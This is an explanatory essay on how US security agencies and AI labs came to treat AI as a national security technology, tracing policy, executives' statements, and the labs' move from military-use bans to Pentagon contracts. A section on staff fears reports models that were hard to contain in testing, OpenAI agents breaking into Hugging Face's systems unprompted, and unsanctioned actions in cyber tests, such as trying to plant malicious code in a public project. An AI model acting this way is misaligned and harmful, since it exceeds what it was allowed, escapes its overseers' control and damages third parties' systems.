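# How AI companies and national security agencies came to treat AI as a national security technology

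## What it means to treat AI as a national security technology

Governments treat a technology as a matter of national security when they buy it for their armed forces, test it for dangers and decide which foreigners may have it. Over the past decade the United States has begun to do all of this with artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly with the large general-purpose models that companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI train and sell. These companies, the AI labs, increasingly describe their products as relevant to military power, intelligence and defence against attack. How far the labs and the security agencies have converged on this view, and how far it governs what they do, has to be judged from the evidence.

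### Terms

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. The Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on selling such goods abroad, similarly define a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction (text reproduced on CustomsMobile). AI fits this definition unusually well because the same model can often serve both kinds of use without modification. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software for an engineer to repair can also find it for an intruder to exploit.

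A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Definitions differ on how to measure this. A White House National Security Memorandum of October 2024 used performance on public benchmarks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024), used the amount of computation in training, together with a possible threat to national security. Under either definition, a model leaves the frontier when better ones appear, but any help it could give to someone building a weapon stays the same.

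Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs are good enough. Anyone with the files that store the weights can run the model on suitable hardware, or train it further, without the developer's permission. Labs usually keep the weights of their best models private and let customers send requests over the internet. Some developers publish the weights instead, and these models are called open-weight. In the 2024 memorandum, the White House counted weights among the "critical technical artifacts" that foreign spies would want, because having them greatly lowers the cost of getting a model's capabilities.

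Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks that stop a model from helping with forbidden tasks. A usage policy is a company's rules on what customers may do with its models. The two overlap only partly. A filter can block a request for a nerve agent recipe, but it cannot detect what an intelligence officer does with a summary the model wrote. For that, the company can rely only on its policy and contract. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes safeguards as open to circumvention and left to each firm to decide. Anyone with enough technical skill can remove them from an open-weight model.

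### A technology built for civilian customers

AI is unusual among national security technologies because companies paid for most of its development. Nuclear energy passed from universities to a government weapons programme and only then to companies, whereas CNAS points out that companies have led in AI while its capabilities and risks were still being discovered. The Biden White House's 2024 memorandum, available as AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), opens by acknowledging that the recent shift in the field took place "mostly outside of Government" and that much of the necessary expertise is in the private sector. "Mostly" is fair, since the Pentagon's research agency had funded university work on AI from the 1960s. But labs built the large language models of the 2020s outside any defence programme, to write, program and answer questions for businesses and the public.

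The state arrived late, as a buyer, a tester and a controller, and its bargaining position differs in each role. As a buyer, it is one of four markets that CNAS counts for AI companies, alongside businesses, consumers and the companies' own internal use, so a lab that dislikes the government's terms can in principle rely on the other three. As a tester, it needs the company's cooperation as long as testing is voluntary. It can act without the company's consent only as a controller, but its restrictions then also affect civilian customers, because they use the same product.

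The company that develops a frontier model also decides who can use it and for what, setting those terms in its usage policy and customer contracts before any government official reads them. When a government commissions a missile, it makes those decisions itself from the start.

### The agencies

The Pentagon, the US defence department, has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), its director now also decides which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards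 agency, NIST, tests commercial AI models. It began as the AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISI in June 2025. NIST now describes it as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

Another Commerce office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, handles export licences. It maintains the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of controlled items, and amends it through rules such as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018). The Energy Department's laboratories look after the country's nuclear weapons and hold the secret data that testers need to judge what information a model can provide about them. Officials use "national security enterprise" as a collective term for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a security role.

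### US policy from 2021 to 2024

The official starting point is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* of 2021. The commission, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called AI the "quintessential 'dual-use' technology", warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade, and urged the Pentagon to reach military readiness for AI by 2025. In October 2023 President Joe Biden created a legal category, the "dual-use foundation model", in the executive order published as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,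 automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control. A model still counted if it had safeguards against such uses. Using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial supply for defence, Biden required developers of these models to report on their training runs, the protection of their weights and the results of safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order led to Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, as CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* recounts. The memorandum told the security agencies to use frontier models, and assigned voluntary unclassified tests to the AI Safety Institute, classified tests of cyber capability to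 the NSA, and tests of nuclear and radiological risk to the Energy Department. Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, and the memorandum in June 2026, through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

### Three claims to check

The statement that the United States treats AI as a first-order national security technology combines three claims: that insiders at AI companies and national security agencies believe it is one, that institutions exist to act on that belief, and that the law treats AI as a strategic good. Each could be true without the others. "First-order" also has to mean more than "relevant", since governments take a security interest in steel and wheat too. A reasonable reading is that when security and commerce conflict, security usually prevails, or at least the people involved expect it to.

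#### Belief

Public statements are the easiest evidence to find but the least reliable, because some of them serve the speaker's interests. A lab that calls its models strategically vital is also making a case for contracts, public money and obstacles to Chinese competitors. The 2021 commission, for example, included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft alongside Schmidt, and it recommended doubling non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. The commissioners may well have been right about the technology, but their companies also stood to gain if Washington agreed. Officials have interests too, since they have budgets and jurisdictions to defend.

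Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence, such as a lab holding back a model it could sell or an official blocking a sale by an American company. Agreement between people who otherwise oppose each other is also better evidence. The claim would be weaker if well-informed insiders thought the danger was exaggerated, or if leaders ignored what they said in speeches when they set prices and release dates. Some officials are suspicious of the language of national security itself. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, he complained in the Commerce Department's announcement about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", though he also promised that AI systems would stay secure by national security standards.

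A company and an agency can both believe that AI is a national security technology and still disagree about who decides how it is used. For example, a company may refuse to let the military use a model in some way because it thinks the model is dangerous, while the military may want the model for much the same reason.

#### Institutions

An office can formally exist but do very little. The signs that it does substantial work are staff, money, secure facilities, access to models before release, and survival under a new president.

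The government's AI security work has survived better than the fate of Biden's two documents would suggest. The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI and redirected it, but did not close it. CAISI has since signed agreements on pre-release testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its earlier partnerships, according to NIST. NIST also reports that TRAINS, a task force on the security risks of AI that includes Commerce, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the NSA, had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. CAISI also still works with industry on methods. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of chemistry risk that Scale AI released in October 2026.

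ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the same office was tiny, had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. A weak office can still run useful tests, but outsiders cannot judge tests they never see, and a lab has less reason to trust findings that go through political officials. The office also cannot insist on access where participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service noted that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other frontier developers and did not let the public see the testing. This evidence counts against the institutional claim, because one would expect a government that made AI a top priority to staff its main civilian testing office properly. It leaves open what the NSA and the Energy Department laboratories do in classified work.

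#### Law

A strategic good here means something the state may withhold from buyers or claim for its own use, whatever the owner wants. American law offers many ways to do this. Researchers at Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute listed ten "policy levers" that the US government could apply to AI, ranked from most to least likely to be used for explicit security purposes. Research spending came first and export controls third. Secrecy orders and the Defense Production Act ranked lower, and the "born secret" doctrine, under which certain information is classified from the moment it exists, came last.

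Some of these measures are stronger evidence than others that the government treats AI as a national security technology. A research grant is weak evidence, because the US government funds research on nearly everything. Being subject to the export regulations is also weak evidence, because they cover purely civilian goods such as toasters. Stronger evidence would be a licence requirement for a particular model or its weights, a ban on some class of customers, or an order compelling a company to supply the government. Biden's 2023 reporting rule falls somewhere in between, because it required developers to hand over information but did not restrict what they could train or sell.

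Any later change started from a low baseline. In its 2021 *Blueprint for Action*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence advised that export controls on AI algorithms "would likely be ineffective" because the algorithms were already in wide commercial use. It wanted controls on the machines that make advanced chips, above all lithography equipment, which only a few companies in allied countries could supply. Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET reached the same conclusion about general-purpose AI software in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*. The commission explained the underlying problem in *Technology Protection*: many of the components most critical to security were also common in business, so tight rules would hurt American companies and loose ones would help rivals. A 2018 law required the Commerce Department to identify "emerging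 and foundational" technologies essential to national security, but by March 2021 it had not named any.

An export licence for a named AI model would therefore break with the commissioners' 2021 advice, though perhaps not contradict it, because they had in mind algorithms that anyone could already obtain. The weights of an unreleased frontier model are stored on one company's servers, which makes them much easier to control.

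Any arrangement that a company can withdraw from would count against the legal claim. The Congressional Research Service reads the presidential order of June 2, 2026 in roughly this way. In its reading, the order groups advanced models with sensors, lasers and other potential dual-use tools that governments want to examine early, but it asks companies to cooperate and creates no licence requirement.

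## What company leaders, staff and officials say about AI as a weapon

People who call AI a weapon can mean that a model does damage directly, for example by breaking into a bank's network or steering an armed drone. They can also mean that a model helps someone make a weapon, such as a pathogen. Or they can mean, more broadly, that the country with the best AI will have the strongest economy, science and armed forces. Speakers often switch between these meanings, although the remedies differ. A government that fears break-ins and pathogens has reason to restrict who can use a model, while one that fears losing national power has reason to speed up its own companies and keep chips from its rivals.

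### The model as a weapon

On June 4, 2026, two days after President Trump's order on advanced AI, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a Washington Post conference that he was worried about the "cyber weapons" companies were releasing. He named Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds security flaws in software. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies had to be careful about "what they call weaponization potential", which suggests that he took the phrase from the labs. His agreement with Anthropic carries some weight because the two were opponents. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in a dispute over military use. But the dispute may also have given Michael a reason to make the company look reckless.

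Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first dealt with the subject as a risk to banks. In April 2026 he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's leaders to an urgent meeting about the cyber risk from Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* reports that he then steered the administration away from a hands-off approach and helped shape the June order.

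Over the same months Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised his estimate of the cyber danger. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI-led cyberattacks had already happened, including large ones for state espionage. He ranked them below biological attacks because they were much less likely to kill people and defenders had some hope of keeping up. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he thought Mythos had proved "beyond doubt" that models were tools of strategic consequence for nations. His other example of a model as a weapon, a swarm of millions or billions of autonomous drones that could defeat any army, is still a forecast. He feared that autocrats might control such a swarm, but also that a democratic government might turn one on its own citizens.

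Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at first described cyberweapons as something other countries would build. In *Who Will Control the Future of AI?*, a Washington Post article of July 2024, he warned that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would use it to spy on their citizens and attack other countries' computers. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its own Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, so Altman was worried about the model's own conduct as well as its misuse.

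### Help with making weapons

Amodei's January essay makes the most detailed case by a company leader that AI helps people make weapons. He argues that few people who want to kill at random have the training to make a pathogen, while those with the training usually have careers and a lot to lose, so few of them want to. A model that could coach a novice through the work for weeks or months, much as technical support talks a customer through a repair, would enable people who already have the motive to do it.

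Amodei wrote that, as of mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements indicated that models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He thought models were probably close to the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon. Anthropic was testing its own products, however, and tripling a very small chance still leaves a small one. Amodei thought the best objection was that disturbed people may lack the patience for a project lasting months or may not want a weapon that could infect them. He answered that this was flimsy protection, since terrorists have shown patience before and one success would be enough.

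Two months earlier, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories, were more cautious about what AI could already do. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) found that AI did not yet seem to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of society or the nation. But they suspected that this reflected only the state of the technology, and they described safeguards on models as "notoriously brittle".

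Misuse by small groups is also the danger rival governments agree on most easily. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that at their Beijing summit in May 2026, American and Chinese delegations discussed a protocol to stop "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models.

### AI as national power

Amodei made the best-known comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in January 2026, when he told Bloomberg that letting Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). The comparison is about national power, since a processor is harmless by itself. He argued in the January essay that chips and the tools for making them are the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and that China is several years behind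 in producing advanced chips in quantity, so selling them now would help an authoritarian state through the years he expects to matter most.

In June he went further and wrote that countries must plan around AI, "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". He imagined a data centre running the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. A country three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. In the same essay he proposed regulating models like aircraft, with mandatory tests and government power to block unsafe releases. He thought models might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", perhaps soon, but did not yet want rules for that stage.

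Other company leaders have made similar claims in milder language. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and Google executive James Manyika wrote in February 2025 that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to build AI that supports national security. Hassabis has also argued that global coordination becomes more essential as superhuman AI approaches, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", as quoted in law professor Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

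Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, agrees with them about the stakes. In June 2026 he said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). He treats a Chinese lead as worse than the danger from any particular model, even though his department had spent the spring worrying about bank security.

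Generous and colleagues explain a mechanism that such speeches leave out. They argue that defence planners have always relied on their country developing weapons at the same pace as science gives its enemies new options. American planners expect to keep the Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, in service until late this century, so they need some idea of what science will allow by then. AI has made such estimates unreliable. At the rate of progress before AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, biologists would have reached its accuracy in the 2070s. AI has also identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken more than a century to find without it.

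AI also changes the economics of research. A small team of mathematicians might spend a million dollars on one long-shot idea for breaking a code. By the paper's estimate, AI agents can generate and test a thousand new algorithms for a few hundred dollars. Even if the agents' ideas are far worse on average, they can be worth generating as long as it costs little to tell which ones work. The same reasoning applies to research on shaped explosive charges and submarine detection.

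The three conclude from this that the United States cannot preserve its security on its present course. They also say that, to their knowledge, AI has not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. These claims are compatible because their argument concerns weapons that will still be in use decades from now. They propose a large research effort, including at the national laboratories, to find out what threats AI could create, so their employer would benefit.

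### What staff are afraid of

The labs' employees worry more about losing control of the models than about enemies using them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. One proposal under debate was to keep the best models inside the companies, but an Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

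During testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that more senior employees were more concerned, Fortune (2026) reported. He said the companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

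A model that attacks computers on its own has effects like a weapon's, but no one is aiming it. Generous and colleagues did treat a rogue AI as a possible threat to the state, and noted that it might be impossible to deter. Still, the staff's testimony is poor evidence that AI workers see their products as weapons, and anonymous sources who chose to talk to a reporter may not be typical. There appears to be no systematic survey of what lab employees or security officials think about AI as a weapon, so we don't know how common these opinions are.

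The insiders were at least not repeating what Washington told them. In February 2026, a round of their warnings was preoccupying the business and technology worlds, but Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that the subject hardly registered in the White House and Congress. Bessent did not meet with the bank chiefs until two months later.

### Two earlier strategies

Much of the current vocabulary comes from two documents that circulated widely before Mythos. One is *Situational Awareness*, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He measured AI progress in powers of ten of "effective compute", which combines the computation used in training with the savings from better algorithms. Computation and algorithms were each adding roughly half a power of ten a year. He extended those trends and expected a leap by 2027 as large as the one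 from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023), enough for models to do the work of AI researchers. Huge numbers of copies of these models might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

Aschenbrenner argued that whoever built superintelligence first would gain a military lead equivalent to decades of progress in weapons technology. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a better-equipped coalition quickly routed a large Iraqi army. He wanted the labs to guard their secrets against Chinese spies, and he predicted that the US government would be running its own superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028.

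The technical part of Aschenbrenner's forecast has held up better than the political part. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. But the government has not taken over the labs. The June order set up a voluntary review of advanced models, and Anthropic has since gone public. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund based on his forecast, so he also profits if others come to believe it.

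*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, was partly a warning against the kind of race that Aschenbrenner expected. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who had led the 2021 commission, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. They argued that if a country came close to decisive superiority in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their strategy combined this deterrence with non-proliferation, which meant keeping chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and competitiveness, which included making more chips and drones at home.

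Outsiders can hardly test the deterrence theory, because states seldom admit to sabotage and a quiet year would look the same whether deterrence had worked or no country had tried to pull far ahead of the others. The non-proliferation proposals are closer to what governments have since done. The Beijing talks of May 2026 had much the same purpose, and the Commerce Department later imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

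### Whose interests the language serves

Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, thinks officials and companies use the language of national security to get rid of regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and he also warned of authoritarian regimes that use AI for military purposes. A few months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to beat China, but it did not become law.

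Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a lead gained by deregulating lasts, rules slow innovation substantially, and speed brings more security than oversight does. He rejects all three assumptions. As evidence that leads don't last, he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If leads are that short, mismatches like the one Amodei describes between swordsmen and Marines will be rare. However, a gap in test performance is a poor measure of military advantage, and access to chips may matter more than the quality of the best model at a given time.

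Abiri expects frontier models to help modestly equipped groups make biological weapons, and wants more regulation for that reason. He objects to treating the danger as a reason to deregulate. His argument gives more reason to distrust a company that cites China when it opposes a safety law than one that cites bioweapons when it supports such a law.

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports the charge that Anthropic stokes fear to limit competition, and mentions the company's $200 million Pentagon contract. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement" by a company that advertises its worries. A detractor inside the administration complained that Anthropic was "using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*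 (2026).

The evidence that security talk wins contracts is circumstantial, since a defence department would presumably buy capable software however its makers described it. The state transparency laws that Anthropic supported exempt smaller companies, which weakens the charge that it is trying to suppress start-ups. The mandatory testing that Amodei proposed in June would apply to Anthropic's own models too, although the company already spends heavily on safety tests and would probably find it easier to comply than some of its rivals would.

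A different objection is that claims about national power are too vague to assess. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated.

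*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains more fully why a good model might be slow to bring power. It compares AI with electricity and the internet. Inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting organisations to change how they work are separate steps, and the last can take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Against misuse, they prefer resilience, such as better defences in the systems that attackers target, to trying to keep the technology in a few hands. They explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, so it doesn't show how quickly armed forces will adopt it. The Los Alamos paper nonetheless supports their expectation of slow adoption. It argues that a shortage of computing infrastructure and slow procurement leave the Pentagon and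 its partners little able to use the most powerful models.

Armies adopt AI slowly because they have to reorganise to use it, which is a good reason to doubt that a lead of a few months in AI will decide a war. This applies much less to cyberattacks. An intruder can start using a model that finds security flaws on the day of its release, while a hospital or a bank may take months to repair its systems.

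### Statements that cost the speaker something

Company leaders have said some things that self-interest alone does not explain. When Amodei attacked the chip sales to China, Nvidia and Microsoft had recently announced plans to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, as eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) pointed out. He was publicly telling the US government to deny Nvidia, one of his backers, a large market. Anthropic also stood to benefit, since fewer chips for China would mean weaker Chinese competitors.

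OpenAI delayed Astra by some weeks while it was preparing to sell shares. By early September it expected to release the model broadly soon, with the strongest cyber capabilities restricted at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In the same period Anthropic, usually the more alarmed of the two, maintained that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. It has since delayed a model's training in order to improve security. These sacrifices are real but small for companies that describe their products in such terms.

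Bessent's position counts against the view that the labs talked Washington into its opinion of AI. He has refused to let the government become a "liability shield" for the companies, saying that their demand for one was good business for them but bad for the public (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In an October interview, he criticised alarmism without solutions as a failure of leadership and said that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

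## How AI companies went from refusing military work to Pentagon contracts

At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Meta still banned military use of their models, and Google had a five-year-old pledge not to build AI for weapons. By May 2026, OpenAI and Google had both agreed to run their models on the Pentagon's classified networks under any-lawful-use terms, which let the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one the company's usage policy prohibits. The companies changed their own rules before the large contracts came.

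### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help find targets. Google signed a contract to work on it in September 2017. According to Fortune (2018), the contract was part of a push by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, into government work that Amazon and Microsoft dominated. After reporters revealed the contract in March 2018, more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel it, and about a dozen resigned. The Intercept (2018) reported that more than 700 academics signed a separate letter. On June 1, Greene told staff that the 18-month contract would run out in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven".

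Six days later Google published a set of AI principles, in which it promised not to build weapons, other technologies mainly meant to injure people, or surveillance tools that broke international norms. It also said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, assured customers that Google was still doing everything it could for the military within these limits. It isn't clear that the principles would have ruled out Maven. Software that picks out objects in a video is not a weapon, although one could argue that it helps to injure people if an airstrike follows.

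The protesting employees kept Google out of Maven for some years, but the programme continued without the company. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Maven's later software, from the data company Palantir, ran on Anthropic's Claude until 2026, when the Pentagon moved it to other companies' models.

### New rules at four companies

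OpenAI rewrote its usage policy on January 10, 2024, and dropped its ban on "military and warfare" without announcing the change. A spokesperson told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply (*OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, 2024). OpenAI later explained that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the old ban allowed this, Verdict reported.

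That complaint about the old wording is fair, since repairing public software is clearly defensive work. But if OpenAI had wanted to allow only such work, it could have written an exception for it. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of AI systems, objected that the new policy put compliance with the law ahead of safety, because developing weapons and fighting wars are often lawful. The old ban may have had little effect in practice, since OpenAI would not tell The Intercept in 2023 whether it would enforce it.

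In June 2024 Anthropic announced contract terms that made exceptions to its usage policy, letting selected government agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis. Its stated reasons were fighting human trafficking, exposing covert influence and sabotage campaigns, and warning of military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. At first the terms covered only models in a lower tier of the company's own risk scale. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* more generally allows Anthropic to fit its restrictions to an agency's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the safeguards adequate. Anthropic decides case by case, so an outsider who reads the public policy can't tell what a particular agency may do.

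In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents and that Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. He argued that the world would settle on some standard for open models with or without the United States, that China was investing heavily in its own, and that an American standard would be better for democracies.

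Llama's terms still banned military and espionage uses for everyone else. Mobile World Live reported that Meta extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Because Llama is open-weight, Meta could enforce the ban only through its licence, which a foreign army could ignore. The exception mattered mainly to American contractors, who care about complying with licences.

In February 2025 Google became the last of the four to change course when it deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue. *Responsible AI*, the post in which Hassabis and Manyika announced the change, gives several reasons: AI had become a general-purpose technology as widespread as mobile phones, governments and standards bodies had written common rules for it, and countries were competing for leadership. The first two explain why a company might revise its principles, but only the third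 is a reason to drop a promise about weapons.

The table compares the old and new rules. Google's revised wording is from The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025).

| Company and date | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | No use of the service "to harm yourself or others", for example to "develop or use weapons" |
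| Anthropic, June 2024 | No use for weapons, disinformation campaigns, censorship or malicious cyber operations, with no special terms for governments | The same bans, but selected agencies may do "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" |
| Meta, November 2024 | No use of Llama for military, warfare, nuclear or espionage purposes | The same ban, except for US agencies and contractors working on national security, and those of four allies |
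| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", in line with international law and human rights |

Meta and Google justified their military work by pointing to competition between countries, an argument with no obvious limit. If democracies must lead in AI, that is as much a reason to help with weapons as with aircraft maintenance. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to particular tasks that most people would accept, but the Pentagon soon wanted help with more than those tasks.

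### The contracts of July 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. The office listed warfighting, intelligence and office administration among the areas where the department wanted to use AI (CDAO, 2025).

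The $200 million ceiling was the most the government could spend. OpenAI received its award a month before the others, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon committed just under $2 million of the $200 million at signing. A contract record on the procurement site HigherGov still lists the value as $1,999,999 after an extension to June 2027. Even the full $200 million would have been small compared with OpenAI's or Google's civilian sales. Both companies probably had more to gain from learning what the Pentagon needed and getting their models into its systems.

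The Pentagon said less about safety. When DefenseScoop asked how the office had vetted the four companies' models before the awards, an official described the contracts' purpose only in general terms.

Much more became public in September 2026. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents are the four contracts and later amendments, many of them heavily redacted. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, has posted them.

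The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. The intended uses ran from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting", which the Pentagon had mentioned in its own announcement. The prototypes then became the basis for the AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. The two sides had also agreed to work together surprisingly closely.

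All four agreements contain an information-sharing provision, under which the department and the company give each other data. A customer buying finished software has little need for such a provision, but it makes sense for a prototype. Engineers cannot design a tool for intelligence analysts without knowing what the analysts' material and tasks are like, and the department has to know how the model behaves to judge the tool. The Pentagon hinted at this in July 2025, when it said the awards would help the companies understand national security needs. Labs with such contracts presumably learn things about military problems that other labs do not.

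Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the contracts had company engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She thinks this casts doubt on the limits the labs say they have placed on military use. The released pages show that the labs had agreed to help build military systems well before they began to argue in public about red lines. They don't show any company breaking its limits, but the redactions may cover the clauses needed to determine whether one did.

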